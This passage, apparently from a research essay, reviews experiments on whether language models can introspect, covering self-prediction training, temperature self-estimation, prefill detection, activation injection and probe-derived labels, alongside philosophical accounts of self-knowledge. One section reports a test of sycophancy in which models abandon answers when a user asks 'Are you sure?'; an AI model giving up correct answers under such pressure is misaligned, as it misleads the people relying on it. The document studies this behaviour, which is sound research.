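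The last of the main results concerns probabilities. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The chance that the second letter is "a" is then

Pr(a) = Pr(cat) + Pr(bat) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

If the second letter of a model's response to a prompt is "a" 70% of the time, a perfectly calibrated model, asked repeatedly to predict that letter, would answer "a" 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues sampled each of 1,000 prompts 20 times and measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the real ones. On animal lists, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after it trained on another model's. The self-trained models were also well calibrated for their second and third most likely responses. They can't have learned this from the training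 answers, which recorded only the single response given at temperature 0. Self-training gave Llama a clear advantage in predicting first words and second characters, but not in predicting its multiple-choice answers or ethical choices.

### Why a rerun would give these results

Self-simulation explains the gap between the two predictors without supposing that Llama knows any general facts about itself. When GPT-4o reruns the computation, it produces what GPT-4o would say, and examples of Llama's behaviour can only partly correct this.

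Rerunning the computation explains the second experiment just as easily. Fine-tuning on Claude's responses changed the model's parameters, and any later rerun uses the changed parameters, so the predictions change with the behaviour.

Calibration follows from how sampling works. The model samples a token only after the forward pass, so while simulating its response, the network would still have some mixture of "cat", "bear" and "bat". If the later layers convert the whole mixture into second letters, the letters come out in roughly the right proportions, whereas a stored fact such as "I usually say cat" would give "a" every time.

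Lindsey describes a rival explanation. Models may simply be better at predicting models that are more similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) take this view. After allowing for similarity, they found that models were no better at reporting their own sentence probabilities than closely similar models were.

The similarity account is largely compatible with self-simulation. Suppose GPT-4o is asked for the second letter of Llama's response to a prompt, and it answers by running the prompt through itself and reporting the second letter of its own response. It will be right whenever the two responses have the same second letter. A near-copy of Llama using this method would be right almost every time. Self-simulation therefore predicts that accuracy should rise with similarity and peak when a model predicts itself. However, the similarity account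 does undermine the idea that models have a faculty specifically for knowing themselves.

### Where self-prediction breaks down

If a model has to compute its response in a single forward pass, the response can't be very long. Each word of a story depends on the words already sampled, and a 500-word story takes hundreds of passes. Binder and colleagues did find that models failed on long responses. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether they would review a film favourably. GPT-4o couldn't predict even the third word of a response.

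The film reviews are the most informative of these, because a model with general knowledge of its own tastes wouldn't need to write the review to predict the verdict. A person who hates slasher films knows roughly what she will say about the next one. The models' failure suggests that they weren't drawing on such knowledge, but they may also have had no settled taste to know about. One prompt gives little more than a film's title, country, year and director, and asks for strong approval or disapproval. The verdict may then depend on which words the model happens to write first.

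The result for length needs similar caution. In one example, the model has to explain photosynthesis in a short paragraph and predict whether it will use 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more than 20. Almost any short paragraph has more than 20 words, so a baseline that always predicts more than 20 would be very hard to beat. If many of the prompts were like this one, the model's failure to beat the baseline is little evidence about simulation.

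A test of sycophancy gave a different kind of negative result. Binder and colleagues asked models whether they would change a given answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted Llama's responses with 76.5% accuracy.

The answer that might change is only one of four letters, so length can't easily explain this. More likely, whether a model backs down depends mostly on how hard the question is. It will tend to keep its answer to an easy question and give up its answer to a hard one, and an outsider can judge difficulty just as well. Llama may also have been judging difficulty, or it may have simulated the exchange without gaining an advantage. The scores don't show which, because self-simulation only helps where the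 response depends on something specific to the model.

Binder and colleagues also gave the self-trained GPT-4o the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Its score rose from 26% to 41% on predicting its own tokens, the one task that closely resembled its training. Its overall score rose only from 47% to 48%.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found the same limit in newer models. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 questions like Binder's and tested them on held-out categories.

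| Model | Most common answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Before training, Gemma and DeepSeek already scored well above the baseline, unlike most of the 2024 models. Newer models may be able to predict themselves to some extent without this training, though different questions and fewer refusals could also raise the scores. The scores were compared with a baseline, not with another model's predictions, so they show that the models can learn to predict themselves, but not that they do so better than another model could predict them.

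Training did not much improve the models' predictions of how often they behave in certain ways. Blandfort and Pawar asked them, for example, how often they give up a correct answer under pressure in each of many exam subjects, and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rates across several kinds of behaviour. For Llama, the correlation was 0.18 before training and 0.19 after, even though its accuracy on single prompts had risen by almost 28 points.

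We would expect this if the models were simulating themselves. A single rerun can show what a model would say to one prompt. To find out how often it backs down on chemistry questions, the model would have to rerun many questions and count, which is far too much for one forward pass. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize a similar explanation. They suggest that information about the next response is already present in the forward pass that produces it, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. No single pass represents a rate across many situations, so training has no such information to connect to the answer.

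### The wrapper around the question

A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that training taught the models to examine themselves. Every training question adds a phrase such as "suppose you were asked the following" to an ordinary prompt, and fine-tuning may only have taught the models to ignore that phrase. They would then treat "What would be the second character of your response to X?" as "What is the second character of the answer to X?" A model that did this would match its own responses more often than another model would. On this view, the untrained models did badly because they didn't ignore the added phrase and it confused them.

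Binder and colleagues designed their questions to account for part of this. If they had asked only for the response itself, a model could have ignored everything before the prompt and responded as usual. They instead asked for a property of the response, such as its second letter, so a model that would normally output "Fuji" has to output "u". Responding to the prompt as usual doesn't produce the "u" unless the model also extracts the second letter.

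A sceptic can reply that this is ordinary two-step reasoning, like giving the second letter of the capital of France, which nobody calls introspection. Binder and colleagues answer that the two kinds of question draw on different facts. Any capable model will say "a" because the capital of France follows from the training data, but nothing GPT-4o has learned determines which animal Llama would name next, even after thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour.

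People also put wrappers like that one around plain claims. Someone who says "I don't think it will rain" has usually thought about the sky, not her own mind, but others still learn what she believes. Similarly, Llama's "u" carries information about Llama that GPT-4o doesn't have, but this doesn't show that the network treats it as information about Llama.

The two sides largely agree on the mechanism. Both say that the network silently produces its response and then extracts a property of it, such as its second letter. This is self-simulation whether or not the words "suppose you were asked" have any effect. To test whether those words matter, one could ask a model trained to predict itself to predict a different, named model whose habits it has seen described. If it still gives the second letter of its own response, it has learned to ignore the hypothetical framing.

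A small experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* shows how hard it is to rule out the sceptic's explanation. It fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 prompts to give randomly chosen labels as the first or second word of its response. The model then gave the right labels when asked questions it had never seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" Because the labels were random, it couldn't have found them by making a plausible guess. But a model that ignored the question and began its usual response would also get the first word right. The second-word version is easier to pass in the same way because the experiment limited the output to the 50 possible labels, so the model couldn't begin with any other word.

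### Predictions without special training

Fine-tuning can't explain a self-advantage in models that never had it. *Me, Myself, and π* looks for one with Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks with 796 items in all, which it gives to models from several companies as they come:

- In K-th word prediction, the model sees a creative-writing request and names a particular word of the response it would give.
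- For ethical dilemmas, it predicts the probabilities it would assign to two actions after reasoning at length.
- Prompt reconstruction shows it a text and several versions of a question, and it picks the version that produced the text.
- In Heads Up, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model guesses the word.

Across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it on average (p = 0.021). This suggests that the advantage in Binder's experiments wasn't purely a product of training. But the result pools four very different tasks, which don't all call for the same method of prediction.

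The paper forbids chain of thought so that the model can't simulate its own policy, and treats any remaining accuracy as introspection. But the ban only stops the model from rerunning the task in writing. Binder and colleagues imposed the same ban and still proposed self-simulation as the likely mechanism. A silent rerun would work well for k-th word prediction. The model needs only the start of its usual response to predict the first word, and must do more computation in a single pass for each later word. Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Separate scores for each position would help, since self-simulation should produce a steep fall from the first word to the third.

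Prompt reconstruction looks more like inference from output, since any reader can see the text and judge which question it answers best. A model might still do better on its own text by simulation, running each candidate question and checking which one makes the text most likely. A good score therefore doesn't show how much the model relied on each method. The prompt's wording is also a problem, because a model could easily take "I generated the following text" and "caused me to generate" to be about the user.

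Heads Up also depends on visible text, because the copy that guesses the word has only the clues. That copy makes no statement about itself. Nearly every model scored above 90%, so the task barely distinguishes between them.

The ethical dilemmas gave the most surprising result, because the models seem to predict the outcome of a long response, which Binder's models couldn't do. The researchers had a model generate 750 dilemmas by combining a moral conflict, a relationship, a setting and a complication. Three models, including the one that wrote the dilemmas, then judged each of them, and the researchers kept the 196 on which the judges disagreed enough. For each dilemma, they collected three pairs of probabilities for the two actions. The first pair, p, is the average after ten rounds of written reasoning. The second, p*, comes from asking the model for an immediate decision. The third,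 p′, comes from telling the model to predict what its future self will conclude after reasoning, rather than solve the dilemma.

The distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p ∥ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

which is zero when they agree. For GPT-5.2, the prediction p′ was on average much closer to the reasoned result than the immediate decision p* was. *Me, Myself, and π* takes this as definitive evidence that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour.

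That conclusion is too strong, because this measure heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose that GPT-5.2 would put 60% on action A and 40% on B after reasoning, but its immediate decision puts 95% on A and 5% on B. The divergence is 0.56. A prediction of 50% each, which requires no self-knowledge, has a divergence of only 0.02. So the instruction to predict a future self could greatly improve the score just by making the model more cautious. Caution is also sensible on these dilemmas, which were chosen because they are controversial. Ruling this out would require comparing the predictions with a constant 50% each, and with another model's predictions about GPT-5.2 on the same dilemmas.

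Even if the result survives those checks, self-simulation may not explain it. A single pass can't contain pages of reasoning, but it could contain a quick weighing of the considerations that usually decide the answer when the model reasons. Such a shortcut might work for other models too.

### Finding "Fuji" inside the network

Behavioural scores can only make the two steps more or less plausible, because experimenters see only the model's final answer. Binder and colleagues say the mechanism is speculative and suggest studying it in open models such as Llama, whose activations researchers can read and alter.

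*Me, Myself, and π* examines the internals of an open model, Qwen3-32B, but to study a different question, which is how deciding a dilemma at once differs from predicting the decision the model would reach by reasoning. The two runs diverge at layer 60, where attention from the last token is more spread out during prediction. The paper calls this "attention diffusion" and conjectures that it makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly. Replacing the attention pattern in the immediate decision with the one from the prediction accounts for 23.9% of the shift between the two answers.

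This doesn't show that the network first works out a decision and then reports it. The prediction prompt is also several sentences longer than the other prompt, so attention has more words to spread over.

An experimenter could test for the intermediate result directly by finding the activations that carry "Fuji" while the model answers the question about the second letter, and replacing them with the corresponding activations from a run in which the model was about to answer "Everest". If the second step uses the simulated word, the answer should change from "u" to "v". When the model is asked whether its response would start with a vowel, the same replacement should change the answer from no to yes. If both answers change as predicted, the network is probably using a single internal copy of the response. If only one changes, the model may have learned a separate shortcut for each property.

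Such a test might also show that the first step happens automatically. As the network reads the words "Near the summits of Mount" inside the question, it computes probabilities for the next token, as it does at every position, and names of mountains will probably be among the candidates. Later positions can retrieve some of this information through attention, so the model may not need to start a new simulation when it reaches the question about the second letter. It would then be reading a state it had just formed, which makes self-simulation hard to distinguish from direct access. That state would still come from processing the question, not from any earlier conversation in which the model had actually completed the sentence.

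Blandfort and Pawar suggest two further tests of their account. The first is to have the model write out its response before judging it. If it does much better this way than when it answers immediately, it has an ability to simulate itself that it wasn't using. The second is to train a probe to predict a model's rates of behaviour from its activations, which would show whether the activations lack the information or the model fails to report it.

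### People rerun things too

People also commonly learn about their own minds by rerunning, and some philosophers think this is the normal way. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans considered how someone answers when asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war. She thinks about the world, just as she would if asked whether there will be one, rather than searching her mind for a belief. She then learns what she believes from her answer about the world. Philosophers call this transparency because one seems to look straight through the question about the mind to the question about the world.

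Robert Gordon called the method an ascent routine. A person answers the plain question and then steps up a level by adding "I believe" to the answer. Gordon also applied the idea to behaviour. Someone who wants to know what she would do in a situation can pretend to be in it, reason as she then would, and see what she decides.

The sceptic gives a very similar account of Binder's models, in which they drop "suppose you were asked", answer the plain question and report the result as their own response. The sceptic means this as a debunking explanation, but on Gordon's view a person who does the equivalent has learned something true about herself in the usual way. Gordon allowed that someone could follow an ascent routine without understanding what a belief is. A model could likewise report its own response correctly without having a concept of itself.

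Alvin Goldman, another defender of simulation, argues in *Simulating Minds* (2006) that people predict one another by feeding pretend beliefs and desires into their own decision-making and attributing the outcome to the other person. To do this, the simulator has to recognise what state she has ended up in, and Goldman thought she does that by introspection. Gordon denied that any such step was necessary.

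Their disagreement also applies to the second step in Binder's account, where something in the network has to read "Fuji" to produce "u". Someone who sides with Goldman could say that self-simulation involves a little direct access, to the simulated response if not to the original one. Singh and colleagues would answer that producing "u" from "Fuji" doesn't require the model to represent "Fuji" as its own response. The models' behaviour fits their view, since nothing in Binder's tasks requires the network to distinguish "the word I would say" from "the word that comes next".

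Rerunning can reveal only so much, for people as well as models. Evans's method works for opinions because an opinion is supposed to be based on the facts, so considering the facts again usually leads to the same opinion. It works badly for headaches, because nobody discovers a headache by thinking about the world. It also works badly for past states of mind. Someone who wonders whether she was angry when she wrote a letter can reread it and see how she feels now, but she may get the wrong answer if she was tired then and has slept since.

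## Reading one's own earlier output

A person can reread a letter she wrote and judge whether she was angry at the time, without considering how she feels now. If the letter has no greeting and half of it is underlined, she probably was, and any other reader would conclude the same. A language model does something similar when it infers its own earlier state from text it has already produced. This is inference from output, and it requires no trace of the earlier state other than the text.

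### Bem's listeners

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory that people also come to know their attitudes partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. In his example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread says he supposes he does, since he is always eating it. His wife could give the same answer on the same evidence. Bem held that a person whose internal cues are weak or ambiguous is in much the same position as an outside observer.

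In 1967 Bem applied the idea to an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. When the students later rated the tasks from -5 to +5, those paid $1 gave higher ratings than those paid $20. Festinger and Carlsmith attributed this to cognitive dissonance, an uncomfortable internal state. In their account, a student who lies for a dollar has no good excuse, and relieves the discomfort by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad.

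Bem tested whether the result could arise without the discomfort. He played 75 undergraduates a recording that described a student doing the tasks. Some heard only that. Others also heard that the student had accepted either $1 or $20, and then heard him praise the tasks in words that were the same for both amounts. All estimated how much he had really enjoyed the tasks.

| Average rating of the tasks | Did not lie | Lied for $20 | Lied for $1 |
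|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger and Carlsmith's participants, rating for themselves | -0.45 | -0.05 | 1.35 |
| Bem's listeners, estimating for the participant | -1.57 | -1.96 | 0.52 |

The listeners had told no lies and felt no discomfort, but they also rated the $1 liar well above the other two. They presumably thought that the man paid $20 had praised the task for the money, but that someone who would do it for $1 might mean it. Bem argued that the original participants had drawn the same inference about themselves.

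The match shows that this inference could have produced the participants' ratings, but not that it did. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found evidence that an internal state was involved. They gave students a placebo and then had them write an essay against their own views. Students who had freely agreed to write it usually moved towards the essay's position, but not when the experimenters had told them the pill would make them tense. Those students apparently blamed the pill for their discomfort. So people can give the answers an outsider would give while relying on something the outsider doesn't have, and the same could be true of a model.

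### A setting the network never sees

Sampling temperature is the clearest case of a language model inferring something about itself from its own output. Temperature controls how randomly the next token is picked after the forward pass. Given the same text so far, the activations are the same at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1.5, so temperature can affect the network only through the sampled tokens.

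Comșa and Shanahan tried three prompts on Gemini Pro 1.0, whose temperature can be set from 0 to 2. When they just asked for an estimate, the model usually denied having a temperature, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then told Gemini that it was a language model and did have one. At 1.5 it rambled and gave no estimate. At 0.5 it gave the correct estimate described earlier, citing its "recent responses", but the exchange contains no earlier responses. A model might well describe itself as consistent and accurate at any temperature, so the correct answer could be post hoc reconstruction.

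The third prompt asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge, from that sentence, whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan note that the model's judgments weren't always right and that measuring accuracy wasn't their aim.

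A sentence can be strange because of the prompt as well as the temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* repeats the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varies what the model has to write. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures known mostly from the game World of Warcraft). Each model ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and made 567 judgements in total.

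All four models nearly always answered HIGH when the prompt asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when it asked for a factual one. The topic mattered less, though three of the four answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models may have been judging the sentence or just reacting to the word "crazy" in the prompt, but in either case they were relying on visible text.

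### When nobody beats chance

In their second study, Song and colleagues compared each writer's verdict on its own temperature with the verdicts of outside readers. They used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. The readers saw the sentence and the style and topic the prompt had asked for. Some readers were different models, and others were the same model in a new conversation. Neither the writers nor the readers beat chance, and the writers did no better than readers from other models.

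The first study largely explains the chance scores. Suppose a model answers HIGH for every crazy sentence and LOW for every factual one, and guesses on the rest. Every style appears equally often at low and high temperatures, so the model scores 50% on each style and overall.

The sentences may also have contained little information about temperature, because recent chat models usually give one next token nearly all the probability. G. and Lindsey (2026) measured this in *From Simulation to Enaction* using entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote in its normal role as an assistant, the median entropy was 0.02 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

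As a rough illustration, suppose every word has one alternative and the favourite has a 99% chance at temperature 1. The favourite's chance is then 95.5% at temperature 1.5 and 99.99% at 0.5. More than half of 12-word sentences written at 1.5 would contain only favourites, as would nearly all those written at 0.5. Even a reader who knew these odds could identify the temperature only about 71% of the time. Real sentences contain some much less certain words, which should make the temperatures easier to tell apart, but Comșa and Shanahan chose an older Gemini model because its outputs varied more with temperature than its successor's did.

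Song and colleagues conclude that the models weren't using privileged access to their temperature, and the result supports that for this task. It can't show that the writers reached correct verdicts by reading their output, because the writers did no better than chance. To show that, readers would have to score clearly above chance. If writers and readers both scored 70%, inference from output would be the natural explanation, but if the writers scored 85% while the readers stayed at 70%, the writers would seem to be using something more. The first study provides better evidence for inference from output, because the models' reports changed with the style.

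The result also provides little evidence about access to other states, because temperature never enters the forward pass, so the models had no internal setting to read. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the writers, who gave their verdicts at the temperature they were reporting on, while the readers gave theirs at temperature 0. If the right verdict scores one point higher than the wrong one, a reader at temperature 0 always gives the right verdict, but a writer at temperature 2 gives it only 62% of the time.

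A different model may not be the best outsider anyway. Everyone sees the same text, but each model judges it against its own expectations. The surprise of a token is

S = -ln p

where p is the probability the network gave it at temperature 1. In the opening section's example, where two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the average surprise of the chosen token is 0.43 at temperature 0.5, 0.58 at 1, and 0.69 at 2. A network that tracked how surprising its own text was could therefore estimate its temperature, and it could do so better than a network with different expectations.

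Models do seem to have the information needed to recognize their own text by how little it surprises them. G. and Lindsey found that Llama's activations represent how surprising incoming tokens are. They also had five models read each other's answers to the same 20 questions, and every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading the other models'. But a fresh copy of the model that wrote the text would have the same expectations, so a model that judges its own text better than other models do doesn't necessarily remember writing it. The right comparison for testing such memory is with same-model readers, like those in Song and colleagues' study.

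### Text and memory in the same cache

When a language model rereads its earlier output, it may get more information than the words contain. A letter preserves what someone wrote, while her memory of writing it is stored elsewhere. In a language model, the words and any trace of the state that produced them both reach the network through the cache. For example, the keys and values at the word "ceiling" in an earlier answer may also encode which words were likely to come next, or which flat the model was likely to choose. A report that depends on the earlier text could therefore depend on the words, on traces of an earlier state, or on both.

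The activations at the position just before a word determine how likely the model is to output that word. If the model outputs "bread", the next position holds "bread" itself. The network could compare this word with the earlier activations to judge whether "bread" was the intended output.

The cache doesn't record who wrote a word. The same text gives the same activations, whether the model picked the word or an experimenter inserted it. If the model picks a one-in-a-thousand word at a high temperature, the cache is the same as if someone had prefilled that word. So a model that identifies its own words by how likely they were will misclassify unlikely words it picked and likely words someone else inserted.

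Lindsey also says that telling intended words from prefilled ones must involve estimating how likely the model was to produce them. He says the model could work out from the raw text what it would have said, use the prediction it made at the time, or do something in between.

Ordinary prefills don't separate introspection from inference, because the text itself often shows that the model didn't write it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions where they consistently preferred one of two options, using prefills that took the other side. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these prefills as foreign, with no false alarms. Whether a model flagged a prefill depended mainly on whether the style was wrong, which another reader could also notice. A prefill that contradicted the model's preference mainly made it drift back towards its usual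 answer, often without mentioning that anything was wrong. The models could therefore have flagged prefills by inference from the text, and drifted back because of their preferences without reporting anything about themselves.

### Changing the cache but not the word

Lindsey separates the text from the earlier state by keeping the words fixed and changing the activations behind them. In his prefill experiment, the user asks Claude what word it thinks about when it reads a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly. The experimenter fills in a random word as Claude's reply, and the user then asks whether Claude meant to say that or it was an accident.

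Models usually disown the prefilled word. When Lindsey injected the word's concept while Claude Opus 4.1 processed the sentence, before the prefilled reply, the model disowned the word significantly less often. He tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words, varying the layer and strength of the injection. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply disowned the word. A reply still counted as accepting the word if Opus first claimed it and then backed down. In the "bread" example, the injection led Opus to say it had meant the word, but Opus made up a bizarre reason and then retreated from it.

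The controls test several simpler explanations. One is that any disturbance makes the model more willing to accept the word, so Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept. He compared each model's rate of disowning the word with its rate under this condition or under no injection, whichever was lower, and still found a drop. Injecting the right concept later, during the user's question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect, so the concept needed to be present before the reply. He also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten the text.

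The injection worked best slightly past halfway through the network. The layer about two-thirds of the way through, which worked best in Lindsey's other injection experiments on Opus 4.1, did not work here. He takes this as a sign that models check their words and report their thoughts through different mechanisms.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops of the models Lindsey tested, and many others showed smaller ones. The smaller drops are weak evidence, because he took each model's best result across all layers and strengths. Suppose a model disowns the word 90% of the time regardless of the injection. If he tried 100 combinations of layer and strength with 50 replies each, the lowest rate would usually be around 80% by chance. The Opus result is more convincing because the effect appeared in a particular range of layers and depended on when the injection happened.

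The model was probably only checking whether the word was expected, but the expectation can't have come from the text alone, because the text was the same with and without the injection.

As explained in the opening section, Claude might still be working out from the altered cache what it would have said, instead of recalling an earlier intention. The injection may also have changed what the sentence seemed to be about. If the model represents the crooked painting as having something to do with bread, then "bread" is a reasonable word to think of, and accepting it takes no memory of an intention. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because a network can represent the exact words and an extra topic at the same time. Researchers could check this by asking the model, after the injection ends, to choose the word that best fits the sentence. If it chooses "bread", the change in how it reads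 the sentence may be enough to explain why it accepts the word.

### Swapping the question behind the answer

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama that gives a better idea of when the comparison happens. They used pairs of prompts, one open and one specific, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and the same request about haggis. The model had to answer and then say whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. They told it the chance of this was 50%.

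After the answer was finished, the experimenters replaced the cached keys and values at the user's words with those from the other prompt in the pair. This left the visible text and the activations at the answer unchanged. In one direction, Llama had freely chosen a food, and the replacement came from the haggis prompt. Llama then wrongly reported a prefill. This worked at some point for all eight topics they tried, but making the replacement at the start of the answer worked for only five.

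The experimenters also tested the other direction, using five topics where Llama reliably noticed that they had prefilled an answer to the open prompt with words such as "Haggis is". Llama initially gave the verdict PREFILLED a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the experimenters put the haggis prompt's keys and values in the cache, or the equivalent for the other topics, this probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

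G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama stores an intended topic in the keys and values at the user's words and compares it with the answer when asked. But the model also uses those keys and values to read the question. With the haggis entries in place, Llama may in effect be reading a question about haggis, and anyone reading that question would find an answer about pizza odd and one about haggis normal. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the cache, but it doesn't distinguish a stored intention from a changed reading of the question. Lindsey's injections do this better because they add a single concept instead of replacing the whole question.

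By the time Llama answered, any surprise signal from reading the prefilled words was already in the cache, and the replacement did not remove it. The verdict still flipped, so Llama seems to make the comparison when asked for the report rather than retrieve an earlier surprise signal. G. and Lindsey checked this by splitting the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the network's representations of surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full change. So at least in Llama, the verdict doesn't come from the most obvious internal signal that a word was unexpected.

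### Reasoning on the page

Before giving its verdict, Llama also had to write an analysis of its answer, looking for odd phrasing and changes in style. In one example with a prefill, it wrote that its first sentence seemed more poetic than usual, then gave the verdict PREFILLED. The changed cache could have affected the verdict directly, or only through the analysis, which the verdict then summed up. Asking for an immediate verdict would remove the second possibility.

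When a model writes a chain of thought, its later self-report may just summarise that text. Suppose a model writes that flat A has the higher ceiling and that this buyer likes high ceilings, and then chooses A. If it later reports that it chose A because of the ceiling height, anyone who had read its reasoning could have given the same explanation. The written reasoning may also misdescribe what produced the choice, and an accurate summary would then repeat the mistake.

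Reports of this kind can still be useful. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could estimate its own uncertainty by answering a question several times in hidden output and checking how often the answers agree. If seven of ten hidden answers are "Lisbon" and three are "Porto", it could report 70% confidence. This estimate might be well calibrated, but anyone who can run the model could calculate it the same way.

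An experimenter can test whether a report summarises the written reasoning by editing the reasoning and leaving the choice unchanged. If the experimenter replaces every mention of ceiling height with quiet, and the model then reports quiet as the reason for its choice, the report is probably based on the text. As with the false choices in the opening section, the experimenter should check that the edit hasn't changed the model's real preference.

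Deleting the reasoning is a less useful test because it removes the cached activations along with the words, so a model asked to explain its choice can use neither. It still has the listings and the choice, so it can rerun the comparison or come up with a plausible reason. Some systems routinely delete the reasoning before the user's next message.

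## Predicting the report from the prompt alone

Deleting a model's earlier output removes one source of correct self-reports, but the question can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone shows a model the sentence "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" and asks whether its activations represent the behaviour as morally acceptable. The model says no, which matches the result of a probe on its activations, but anyone who read the sentence would have guessed the same answer.

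Researchers can test how well a model's reports can be predicted without its later activations by using an input-only baseline, a predictor given only the prompt. If the baseline is as accurate as the model, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it has access to its own states. If the model is more accurate, it may have direct access, but it may also be rerunning the computation, which the baseline can't do.

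### Labels made from activations

In biofeedback, people watch a live measurement of their own body, such as heart rate or brain activity, and learn to regulate it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave models first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour and asked them to predict labels computed from the models' own activations.

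The first step is to choose a direction, which is a set of weights, one for each activation in a layer. The model reads a sentence, and the experimenters average its activations over the sentence's tokens. They multiply each average h_i by its weight w_i and add up the results to get a score:

s = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_d·h_d

For example, a tiny layer with average activations of 2, -1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 gives a score of 0.4. The experimenters then label the high-scoring sentences 1 and the low-scoring sentences 0. They show the model a series of labeled sentences and ask it to label a new one. The prompt doesn't explain the labels, so the model has to infer their meaning from the examples.

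One direction came from a probe trained to tell moral sentences from immoral ones, and the others were principal components. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most across the sentences, the second is the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Most of the components had no obvious meaning.

Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels better as it saw more examples. It did best on the morality direction and better on early components than on later ones. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor some of their activations, though only in a small part of the space of possible directions.

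The result for the morality direction has a simpler explanation. High scores go mostly to moral sentences, so the model could learn from the examples that 1 means moral, and then judge whether each new sentence is moral, as it would in any other conversation.

### Taking the meaning out of the labels

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, so that a sentence about loving a baby was no more likely to count as moral than one about hating her. The probe's weights still defined a direction in the activations, and they computed scores and labels from it as before. But the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

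For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained linear probes as an input-only baseline. The probes used the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. Averaged over a sentence, these contain information about which words it uses, but not about their order or anything the network later computes. Given the same number of examples as the model, the probes typically predicted the labels about as well as the model, and sometimes better.

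The argument rests on the data-processing inequality. If a predictor computes its guess g from the sentence t alone, the guess can't carry more information about the label y than the sentence does:

I(g; y) ≤ I(t; y)

When the sentence reveals a lot about the label, the model's success doesn't show that it has access to anything else. Shuffling the labels is meant to remove that information, as the privileged-access condition requires.

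### Is an arbitrary direction a fair test?

A person's inability to report the combined activity of a thousand randomly chosen neurons isn't evidence that she can't tell when she is hungry. Similarly, a model might have access to a few states that matter for its behaviour but not to the arbitrary direction that a shuffled probe finds.

The model also has to learn the direction from examples, which is hard even with perfect access to its activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. As a rough illustration, if these all varied equally and independently, a simple learner that read every activation and averaged over 500 labelled examples would predict new labels with only about 59% accuracy. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Experimenters could measure it by training an ordinary classifier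 on the model's activations for the same examples. If the classifier also failed, the model's failure would be little evidence about its access. Ji-An and colleagues compared Llama with an ideal observer on the directions they used, and Llama did much worse.

The result with shuffled labels therefore removes one reason to think that the models read their activations, which is all that Singh and colleagues conclude from it. It is only weak evidence that the models can't read them.

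A fairer test would use a meaningful state that can't be guessed from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* attempts this by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model receives a score from 0 to 100 and tries to raise it. In one version, the score is higher when a probe finds the model's activations more positive in sentiment. In another, it is higher when they are more negative, and in a third it is random. The text of the three versions differs only in the scores, and the prompt never mentions sentiment.

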